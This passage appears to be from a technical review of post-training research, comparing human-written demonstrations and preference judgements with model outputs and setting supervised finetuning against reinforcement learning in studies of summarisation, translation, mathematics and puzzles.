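The most lopsided results come from datasets that researchers assembled from existing text. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the reference summaries are the "highlights" that the websites print with each article. Labellers gave the highlights an average score of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, 6.23. Length explained part of the difference, but the copied sentences still scored 5.68 after correcting for it.

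The researchers then read 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for someone who had already read the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A T5 model finetuned on the highlights scored 5.92, better than the references it was trained on. Its summaries copied heavily from the articles and were sampled at a low temperature, which probably removed some of the references' less regular faults.

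Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found worse problems in XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles. Each reference summary is the bold text that opens the article, and it can contain facts missing from the rest of the article. Three crowdworkers rated each summary for faithfulness to the article, coherence and relevance.

| Summaries of BBC articles | Rated faithful | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
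|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, finetuned on the references | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples in the prompt | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in the prompt | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

Instruct Davinci was OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model at the time. The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without the references as examples. Adding five references lowered its faithfulness by 20 points, so weak demonstrations can make a model's output worse. Pegasus was also far less faithful than Instruct Davinci was without examples, but the two models differ in many ways, so the references may not be the only reason.

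Zhang and colleagues then hired freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles. Annotators rated these summaries and Instruct Davinci's as comparable overall, so the model's earlier advantage had come mostly from the poor quality of the dataset's reference summaries.

According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), Pu and colleagues found in 2023 that people preferred model summaries to freelancers' by up to 84 per cent. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the typical comparison.

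In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) examined the quality of human references in machine translation. They compared the human text in FLORES-200, a well-regarded multilingual collection of sentences, with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B, a smaller model finetuned on human translations. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated each translation against the source sentence without seeing a reference. The table gives the share of sentences on which the model's translation scored higher than the human text, averaged over German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

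| Direction and model | Wins according to KIWI-XXL | Wins according to XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA-13B | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| From English, ALMA-13B | 42% | 35% |
| From English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

No person judged these translations, and the two scoring models differ on which translator wins more often into English. The difference between the two directions also has a simple explanation that weakens the result. FLORES-200 consists of English sentences that people translated into the other languages, so for translation into English the "reference" is the original sentence, not a human translation.

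An example from Xu and colleagues shows the effect. The English sentence mentions Martelly's fifth "CEP" in four years, and the Chinese version spells out the name, Haiti's provisional electoral council. The models translated the longer Chinese text faithfully, and Xu and colleagues count the English sentence as flawed because it omits the full name. In the opposite direction, where the references are human translations, the models won less than half the time.

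### Why a human answer loses

Human references lost to model outputs by the largest margins because they were scraped from text that nobody wrote as example answers. Reddit summaries, news highlights and the openings of BBC articles served their writers' own purposes. Commissioning new answers removes this problem, as Zhang and colleagues showed by hiring freelancers. The problem is therefore a good objection to reusing old datasets, but it doesn't apply to demonstrations that a developer pays people to write.

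Paid writers can still be hurried or careless. One of Anthropic's prompts was a request to explain how fracking works and whether it harms the environment. The writer began by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works, then gave a statistic that Bai and colleagues consider misleading. The model described the injection of high-pressure water and chemicals, then set out the main arguments on both sides. The writer could have done as well after a few minutes with an encyclopaedia. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators' answers vary widely in quality and that a finetuned model learns from the poor ones too. Better pay, more time and stricter review should help, but they make demonstrations more expensive.

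Human answers can also lose because of differences in taste, even when nothing is wrong with them. As a group, Zhang and colleagues' annotators looked evenly divided between Instruct Davinci and the freelancers, but each annotator consistently preferred one or the other. The freelancers paraphrased more, while the model stitched together phrases from the article.

Suppose that an instruction allows a short or a detailed answer, equally good, and that 60 per cent of judges prefer the detailed one. If human writers are evenly split between the two and the model always writes detailed answers, the model wins 60 per cent of comparisons with short human answers and 50 per cent of those with detailed ones. It wins 55 per cent overall, though its answers are no better than the human ones. Bai and colleagues' figure of 56 per cent is close enough to this that differences in style alone could explain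 it.

Finally, some tasks are beyond the writer's skill. A generalist asked to prove a theorem or draft a contract will produce a poor demonstration however much time they have, which is one reason laboratories now pay specialists. The comparisons above set models against Reddit users, journalists, freelance writers and translators on tasks that an educated adult or a trained translator can do, so they do not show how a specialist's careful answer would fare on harder tasks.

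### Whether judging is easier than writing

The case for preference data assumes that people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one, and some evidence supports this. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84 per cent of the time, so readers notice modest improvements that they didn't think of themselves.

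Judging is also usually quicker than writing. In Lyu, Wang and colleagues' *HREF* (2024), a study of how to evaluate instruction following, annotators took about three minutes to compare two answers. They were paid $16 an hour, so each judgement cost about 80 cents. A freelancer needs about 15 minutes to write a single news summary, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. The tasks differ, so the ratio of five to one is only a rough guide.

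But reliable judgements took effort to get. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers had favoured summaries that copied from the source, and the trained model produced summaries that they rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers paid training, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least accurate labellers. Before reading a post, each labeller had to write down what they took the summaries to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent.

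If every comparison had a correct answer and each judge independently found it with probability p, two judges would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If judges agree 73 per cent of the time, p is about 0.84, so each judge would be wrong about one time in six. Random mistakes of this kind only move the measured win rate towards 50 per cent, and can't make the worse answer win on average. With such judges, a measured win rate of 56 per cent would mean the model's answer was better about 59 per cent of the time.

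Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ. The researchers agreed about 80 per cent of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a supervised model, but only about 65 per cent when both came from the same RLHF model. Judging therefore becomes harder as a model improves and its outputs grow more alike. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent, which suggests that many disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something.

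Judging is much easier than writing when everything the judge needs is on the page, as with a summary of a post they have just read. The advantage shrinks when the judge has to look things up. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the prompt asked for the origin of the word "gaol". The writer and the model both gave fluent answers that traced it to Old French and medieval Latin, but the model's contained subtle mistakes. Bai and colleagues say most readers would struggle to find these without reference material, and warn that human feedback no longer penalises errors properly once they become this subtle. A careful writer could have avoided the mistakes, so a demonstration would have been more informative here than a quick judgement.

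### Length, polish and confident error

Averaging many judgements cancels out random mistakes but not a bias that the judges share. Researchers have most often measured the bias towards longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the people who wrote the posts. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rate against the human summaries by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent for the larger model. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that model and a model of the same size trained to imitate human summaries. The correction can remove a real advantage, though, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

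The edited summaries are a clearer test, because the researchers knew which version was meant to be better. People preferred the improved version 84 per cent of the time overall, but only 76 per cent of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. For the larger reward model, which was trained on the labellers' judgements, the figures were 83 and 63 per cent. Its bias towards longer summaries was stronger than people's, so training a language model to score well on it would have encouraged longer outputs.

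People don't always favour the longer answer, though. Lyu and colleagues balanced longer and shorter answers when selecting them for *HREF*. In that selection, a rule that always chose the shorter answer agreed with annotators 53 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a rule that always chose the longer. On factual questions without a source text, the figures were 62 and 33 per cent. The longer answer had a slight advantage in only a few categories, such as brainstorming and rewriting.

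Polished writing can hide errors in a similar way. On the BBC articles, Pegasus scored higher for coherence than Instruct Davinci prompted without examples, yet crowdworkers found 43 per cent of Pegasus's summaries unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues detected this by asking about faithfulness separately. Asking only which summary was better would have combined the two qualities, and a hurried judge can assess fluency without reading the article. Models used as judges have this weakness too. GPT-4o, for example, preferred the mathematics answers of a model that was usually wrong.

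These biases all tend to favour model answers, which are typically fluent, complete and confident whether or not they are right. The fracking writer honestly admitted ignorance, which surely lost that answer votes. Comparisons that judges decide by reading alone therefore probably overstate how far human demonstrations fall short on factual questions. The comparisons are more reliable for tasks such as summarising, where the judge has the source text and checks the answers against it.

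### What human references are still good for

A human-written answer can contain useful information even when a judge prefers a model's answer. Lyu and colleagues collected people's judgements on 1,752 pairs of model answers and tested how well judge models could predict them, with and without a human-written answer to consult. Every judge strongly favoured model answers over the human ones. Yet consulting the human answer raised agreement with people from 59.4 to 62.6 per cent for GPT-4, and from 66.2 to 67.9 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For comparison, one person agreed with the others 67.0 per cent of the time.

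The benefit varied by task. Llama's agreement rose from 64.8 to 73.0 per cent for questions about a given text, but fell from 65.3 to 62.5 per cent for brainstorming, where the human answer is only one of many good ones. Human answers also worked better for judge models than model-written ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that human answers offer a perspective that model answers lack. Even a plainly written human answer may show which of two polished answers is factually correct.

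Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, developed this into a training method. They gave 11 judge models a reference answer by GPT-4o and explicit instructions on how to use it. Average accuracy against human judgements was 79.1 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for their best prompt without a reference. GPT-4o itself judged better with high-quality human references.

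They then finetuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. Each model then judged its own outputs using the references and was trained on those judgements with DPO. This second stage improved scores by about 20 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a judge model compares answers to general requests. The improvements were about 5 and 4 points smaller when the models judged without the references.

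The references were thus more useful as a standard for comparing answers than for imitation alone, which fits the complaint that the loss gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the reference. However, strong models wrote most of the references, so the study is better evidence for the value of good references than of human ones.

Human writing can also be an excellent target for imitation if the writers are good enough. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared passages that trained writers and AI models wrote in the style of accomplished authors. Expert readers preferred the human passages when the models worked only from a prompt, but they preferred ChatGPT's passages after it had been finetuned on an author's books.

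The trained writers lost to a model that had imitated better writers. This result is a reason to choose demonstrators more carefully, but it does not support the idea that human text in general is too poor to learn from. It also shows that imitation can improve a model on open-ended writing, where objections to reference answers seem strongest. However, few instruction datasets contain writing this good, and training on an author's collected books teaches a model one style rather than how to answer requests in general.

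## Controlled comparisons of imitation with learning from rewards

Researchers compare imitation with learning from rewards by training one copy of a model to imitate reference answers and another to earn rewards, then testing both. They train the models because a judge's preference between two answers doesn't show which answer would train a better model. Several groups have run such comparisons since 2025, and they disagree mainly about whether the comparisons were fair to imitation.

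### What to hold equal

Suppose a developer has 1,000 mathematics problems and trains two copies of a model on them. The first copy imitates one worked solution to each problem, so it trains on 1,000 answers. The second makes eight attempts at each problem, which an automatic check scores, so it trains on 8,000. If the second copy does better, the reason may be the reward, the larger number of answers, or the fact that it wrote those answers itself, in a style it could already produce.

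A fair comparison uses the same base model and prompts, and either matches the number and source of the answers or measures the effect of each in a separate run. Computation is harder to match sensibly because reinforcement learning uses much of it to generate attempts. If the model trained by imitation gets the same amount of computation, it may go over a small set of demonstrations many more times, which can help or harm it.

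### Chu and colleagues: new rules at test time

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the slogan of this debate, used two tasks to test Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test. In a street navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model had the information it needed to follow the new one.

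Both copies started from a model that had already received some SFT. One then received more SFT and the other received reinforcement learning, with equal computation. To test changes of scene, the researchers also trained models on black card suits and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them on routes in other cities.

| Test condition | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
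|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new directions (steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions (steps correct) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

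More SFT lowered every score, and reinforcement learning raised every one. However, the gains with new card values were small and depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the checking program. On the text card game, the damage from SFT is clearer than the benefit of rewards, because reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 6 points with ten rounds of checking but by only half a point with one.

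SFT also did worse than reinforcement learning on the image version of the card game even under the rule used in training, and ten further runs with other settings did not fix this. Chu and colleagues suspect that SFT fitted the many reasoning tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards, as one would expect from a loss that weights every token equally.

The reward-trained model still needed imitation training first. Every run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to score. Starting from a model with too much SFT also failed, because reinforcement learning could not stop the model from applying the old rule.

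### Training with a single fixed prompt

A fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent seems too large to be explained by a failure to learn alone. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a simple cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 correct moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test, the prompt renamed the moves, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down.

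As in the earlier study, the success rate with the new names fell to nearly zero. But when answers to prompts with the new names were scored by the old names, Qwen succeeded 93 per cent of the time and Llama 90 per cent. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. Llama's result on the card game was similar, but Qwen scored only 1 per cent under the old rule, so it must have failed for some other reason.

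The researchers remedied this by varying that part of the prompt. For each Sokoban example, they picked four random words as names for the moves and stated their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they trained on several sets of values for the face cards. In other runs, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning to see whether the models could then solve harder problems. The table gives success rates for Qwen.

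| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, letters for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, numbers from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 2% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 3% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
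| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 69% |

Training on varied prompts let models handle the new names but not harder puzzles, while training on worked reasoning helped with both. This agrees with the earlier experiments on unseen tasks, in which models generalised to new instructions only after training on enough different ones. Training on a dataset with one fixed prompt is hardly instruction finetuning, so the collapse that Chu and colleagues found is weak evidence about models trained on hundreds of tasks.

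The claim that imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning is less secure. Lin and colleagues report only one reinforcement learning run for each model and task, not separate runs with fixed and varied prompts, so they don't show how much varied prompts would have helped it. They also used an odd reward for Sokoban, which gave full marks only for the move a search program had chosen and counted equally good alternatives as wrong. Llama reached just 43 per cent on the training puzzles with this reward, which suggests the run went badly. But on the card game with five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning took Llama to 37 per cent, well above the 23 per cent from imitation with varied prompts and worked reasoning.

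The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The bare answers to the Sokoban puzzles came from a search program, so the result on renamed moves did not depend on rewards. The results on harder puzzles did depend on them indirectly, because the responses being imitated came from a model trained with rewards.

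### Training length, data quality and model size

Other researchers found the same contrast on more realistic material. According to Lin and colleagues' review, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning also improved them in other fields, while SFT often made them worse outside reasoning tasks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced SFT's weak result and then trained for longer.

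Researchers finetuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning by Qwen3-32B, keeping only responses with a correct final answer. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little in coding and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, performance in several of these other areas first fell and then rose above the base model's. The models' responses became very long early in training, then shortened as accuracy recovered. Results from one pass alone would have suggested that supervised finetuning doesn't transfer to other areas.

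With the number and size of training steps fixed, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8 per cent. A developer with a small budget for demonstrations of long reasoning may therefore gain more from reusing them than theory about memorisation would suggest. However, 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate made the model worse even at mathematics.

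The next table shows how Qwen3-14B did after eight passes over different data. "Short solutions" are the same responses without the long reasoning before them. Countdown is an arithmetic game similar to the card game above. The last column is the average score a reward model gave the answers to AlpacaEval's general requests, so it has no fixed scale.

| Training data | MATH-500 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General requests |
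|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% | 1.42 |
| Short solutions | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 1.36 |

Training on NuminaMath, which Ren and colleagues use as an example of lower-quality solutions, made the model worse on all of these tests, including mathematics. Training on worked reasoning about a number game made it better at coding and science, although the game involves neither. The researchers suggest that the model transfers ways of working, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same data, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its method. Training on long reasoning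 also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

These experiments compare only kinds of imitation, so they show that imitation can transfer, but they don't show that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning. The effect of longer training also depends on the data. It improved transfer here, but success on the renamed Sokoban moves typically rose briefly and then collapsed. The difference makes sense if longer training strengthens whatever the data repeats, whether a useful habit of checking or a fixed set of names.

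### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, came closest to a matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of mathematics problems with either reinforcement learning or SFT, then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve benchmarks of more general reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the general benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

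For SFT, they collected answers from two models, the larger Qwen3-14B and the same Qwen2.5-7B after its reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 128 answers to each problem and kept one correct answer, which gave about 15,000 examples from each model. Training on either dataset improved mathematics about as much as reinforcement learning did, but neither matched it on general reasoning. Answers from the reward-trained copy transferred better than those from the larger model, and a mixture with 30 per cent from the larger model did better than either source alone.

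They then changed the number of answers. During reinforcement learning, the model had made eight attempts at each problem, about 138,000 in all, of which about 39,000 were correct. With 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on general reasoning. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total, SFT matched reinforcement learning. The researchers think wrong answers can help because many of their intermediate steps are right. With this many answers, the best mixture took 90 per cent of them from the reward-trained copy and scored higher than reinforcement learning.

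That last result favours SFT a little, because it compares the best of three SFT mixtures, chosen by their test scores, with a single reinforcement learning run. The general average also seems to measure more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2 per cent, the reward-trained model 45.7 and the model trained on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B only 1.1. Guessing would give about 10 per cent, so a score of 1.1 probably means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most responses. This benchmark accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning gained on average, and some of that gain may come from better answer formatting.

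Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because their answers cover more methods. They had a model label the method used in each training answer, which produced a list of 138 methods, many of them rare. Models trained on larger datasets used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. But the researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, and drawing eight times as many answers from one source makes every method appear about eight times as often. The number of covered methods would therefore rise with the size of the dataset even if size helped for another reason.

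They also prove a result for a very simple model in which each question has K correct methods and the test requires a particular one. Reinforcement learning learns all the methods equally. SFT passes the test on methods that make up at least 1/log K of its data, and is right at most half the time on those that make up 1/K or less. The theorem concerns a method's share of the data, which doesn't change on average when a developer draws more answers from the same source, so it can't explain why larger datasets helped. It also assumes the model is equally likely to use each method at the start. A real base model is much more likely to use some than others, and reinforcement learning tends to reinforce the methods the model already uses.

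### Where the targets come from

In both replies, imitation did best with targets from a model trained with rewards. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless it specifies the source of the demonstrations. The cross-entropy loss is the same whether a person wrote the target, a search program found it or a check selected it from the model's own attempts.

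The connection can be made exact. Suppose a reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training maximises the average reward minus the usual penalty, of strength β, for diverging from the starting model p₀. The best possible result is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the starting model is right 1 per cent of the time, this gives a model that is right 60 per cent of the time when β is 0.2, and 99.6 per cent when β is 0.1.

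Now suppose that a developer samples many answers from the starting model, discards the wrong ones and uses the rest as reference answers. Their distribution is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · r(x, y) / Σ p₀(y′ | x) · r(x, y′)

with the sum over all answers y′. The first formula approaches this one as β approaches zero. With enough samples, imitating filtered answers therefore has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning with a very weak penalty. In both, a correct method that was four times as likely as another stays four times as likely.

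Real training does not reach this ideal, and the two methods approach it differently. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new attempts from the model as it improves, so a problem it could not solve at first may become solvable later. Reinforcement learning also directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, while SFT on correct answers does so only indirectly. Several rounds of sampling, filtering and imitation would reproduce the first advantage but not the second.

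Li and Liu use this view to separate two claims that people often confuse. Training *elicits* a capability if it makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. It *creates* one if it lets the model do something it could not practically have done before. The test is to sample the base model many times. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 128 attempts will include a correct answer 72 per cent of the time, and either method can build on it. If it succeeds once in 10,000, that falls to about 1 per cent, and the developer needs something extra, such as hints, tools, a search that preserves promising partial solutions, or answers from a better model.

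Elicitation and creation therefore don't correspond to reinforcement learning and SFT. Reinforcement learning often just makes a model's rare successes more common, while imitating a stronger model's solutions can teach a model things it would never have found. This is a position paper without experiments, and its line between elicitation and creation depends on how many samples a developer has the compute to generate. But it suggests that reinforcement learning should be compared with SFT on answers selected using the same reward.

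The replies to Chu and colleagues partly did this, but they support a narrower conclusion than their titles suggest. Once reinforcement learning has found good answers, SFT on those answers can give another model most of the benefit. This helps developers who can copy from a reward-trained model, as Olmo 3's developers did with DeepSeek-R1, but it doesn't show that the developer of the first such model could have done without rewards.

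### GOLD: rewards from the demonstrations themselves

Some methods use the mathematics of reinforcement learning but train only on demonstrations. Pang and He (2020) introduced an early example, GOLD, in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*. They wanted to train for the quality of the model's own outputs, but argued that letting a model explore was of little use in writing tasks because no reward function could reliably recognise a good text that differed from the reference. GOLD therefore trains only on the reference answers and changes only how much each token counts.

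The method starts from a model trained with ordinary SFT. For each reference token, it multiplies the usual update by the probability the current model gives that token and by a reward based on the probabilities the SFT model gives that token and the next few. If we ignore the reward, the logit of a reference token with probability p moves in proportion to p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.9 moves by 0.09 instead of 0.1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 moves by about 0.01 instead of 0.99. A minimum weight of up to 0.2 can stop the least probable tokens from dropping out of training altogether.

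GOLD thus gives little weight to the parts of a demonstration that the model considers improbable, which is sensible if those parts are mistakes or odd phrasing. On question writing with BART, a pretrained model, GOLD raised the BLEU score from 20.7 to 22.0, and on the BBC summaries of XSUM it raised the overlap in word pairs from 22.1 to 22.6. The benefit was larger when an older model sampled each word from the 20 most probable instead of always picking the most probable one. With this sampling, the model scored 10.1 after SFT and 15.4 after GOLD. As with LIMA, the outputs improved while the loss on unseen references got worse.

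These scores measure similarity to references, and many of XSUM's references are unfaithful to their articles. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer GOLD's outputs, but those comparing summaries judged which was closer in meaning to the reference, without seeing the article. GOLD can reduce the effect of unusual errors in human text but not of common ones, which its reward scores as good writing. It is also designed to narrow the model's output, which adds to the loss of variety.

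A token the model considers unlikely may also be the one worth learning, for example when it corrects a fact the model has wrong. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with newer methods that weight tokens by the model's confidence. These methods do well on reasoning but reinforce the model's existing predictions and suppress the signal from new facts.

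### Learning on the student's own outputs

Ordinary imitation, or supervised finetuning (SFT), trains a model on text it might never have written. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, connects this with forgetting. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, SFT on a new task makes a model forget more of its other abilities than reinforcement learning does, and the amount of forgetting correlates with how far the model's outputs have shifted from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it tends to shift them less.

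On-policy distillation keeps this property without needing a reward. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model works out how probable it would have found each token. Training then lowers

E[Σ log(π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_T(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}))]

where π is the student, π_T the teacher, and the average is over answers that the *student* writes. This is the reverse divergence, measured against the teacher. As in DAgger, the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, but a model replaces the human expert, so the corrections are cheap. The student also gets a signal at every token, where a check on the final answer gives one for the whole attempt. In return, the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities and has to accept its errors.

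Another approach uses reference answers as hints. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), the model first tries each problem alone and learns from the rewards as usual. If every attempt fails, the model sees the opening part of a reference solution in the next round, and more of it after each further failure. Whenever the model succeeds unaided, the hint becomes shorter. The method keeps an answer written with a hint only if it scores higher than all the unaided attempts from the same round. The model then imitates that answer with the ordinary SFT loss, but from the original prompt without the hint, so that it doesn't come to depend on hints.

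Suppose a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time alone and 30 per cent of the time with a hint. Eight unaided attempts have about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one success, while four unaided and four hinted attempts have a 77 per cent chance. Phan and colleagues report that the method consistently improves on reinforcement learning alone. With this method, a human demonstration that is too terse to imitate well, like the expert's mental arithmetic, may still help the model find a solution in its own words.

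### SFT before reinforcement learning

In practice, developers usually combine the two. According to Yu and colleagues, SFT followed by reinforcement learning has become a common way to train reasoning models since DeepSeek-R1. The usual view is that SFT teaches basic ways of reasoning and reinforcement learning refines them.

The arithmetic of rewards shows why this order can help. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r_i has the advantage

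A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group, and training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. If SFT first raises the success rate to 20 per cent, about 83 per cent do.

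The benefit of SFT before reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed without SFT, but they note that DeepSeek's developers succeeded without it using a different base model. Among the studies that Yu and colleagues review, several on models that handle images found that SFT could hinder later reinforcement learning, and one found that SFT helped weak base models but could harm strong ones.

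The main danger seems to be too much SFT before reinforcement learning. Two of the reviewed studies found that early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones. A model that has settled on one way of answering produces similar attempts, so reinforcement learning has little variety to select from. The model that performs best after SFT is therefore not necessarily the best one to train further. The survey mentions a proposal to choose the checkpoint instead by its loss on held-out data, or by whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts.

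Researchers have also tried to merge the two stages by training on both objectives at once. Yu and colleagues cite Limozin and colleagues (2026), who traced some of the reported advantages of such methods to bugs in the training software. After they fixed the bugs, plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best. The survey still lists better ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning as an open problem, so the current recipe is a strong default but may not be the best one.

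### Open-ended tasks and human demonstrations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues say their results may not hold for open-ended or creative writing. A program can't check a story this way, so a developer would have to use people or a reward model to select answers. A model trained to imitate the selected answers would then learn the judges' preference for length and polish, much as it would through reinforcement learning.

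The nearest evidence on general requests comes from Ren and colleagues. Qwen3-14B scored 2.11 on these requests after training on short solutions and 1.42 after training on long reasoning, whereas long reasoning gave the higher scores in mathematics, coding and science. The other two base models in their main comparison also scored higher on general requests after training on short solutions. The best data for training a model to solve problems may therefore not be the best for training it to answer general requests, though these scores came from a reward model and may simply reflect its bias towards a certain style.

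The controlled comparisons also use very few human answers. Most of the demonstrations came from search programs and other models, and the human text in GOLD came from existing datasets. None of these studies paid skilled writers for careful answers to open-ended requests and compared imitating those answers with learning from rewards given by equally careful judges. Stiennon and colleagues had already considered that experiment too expensive in 2020.
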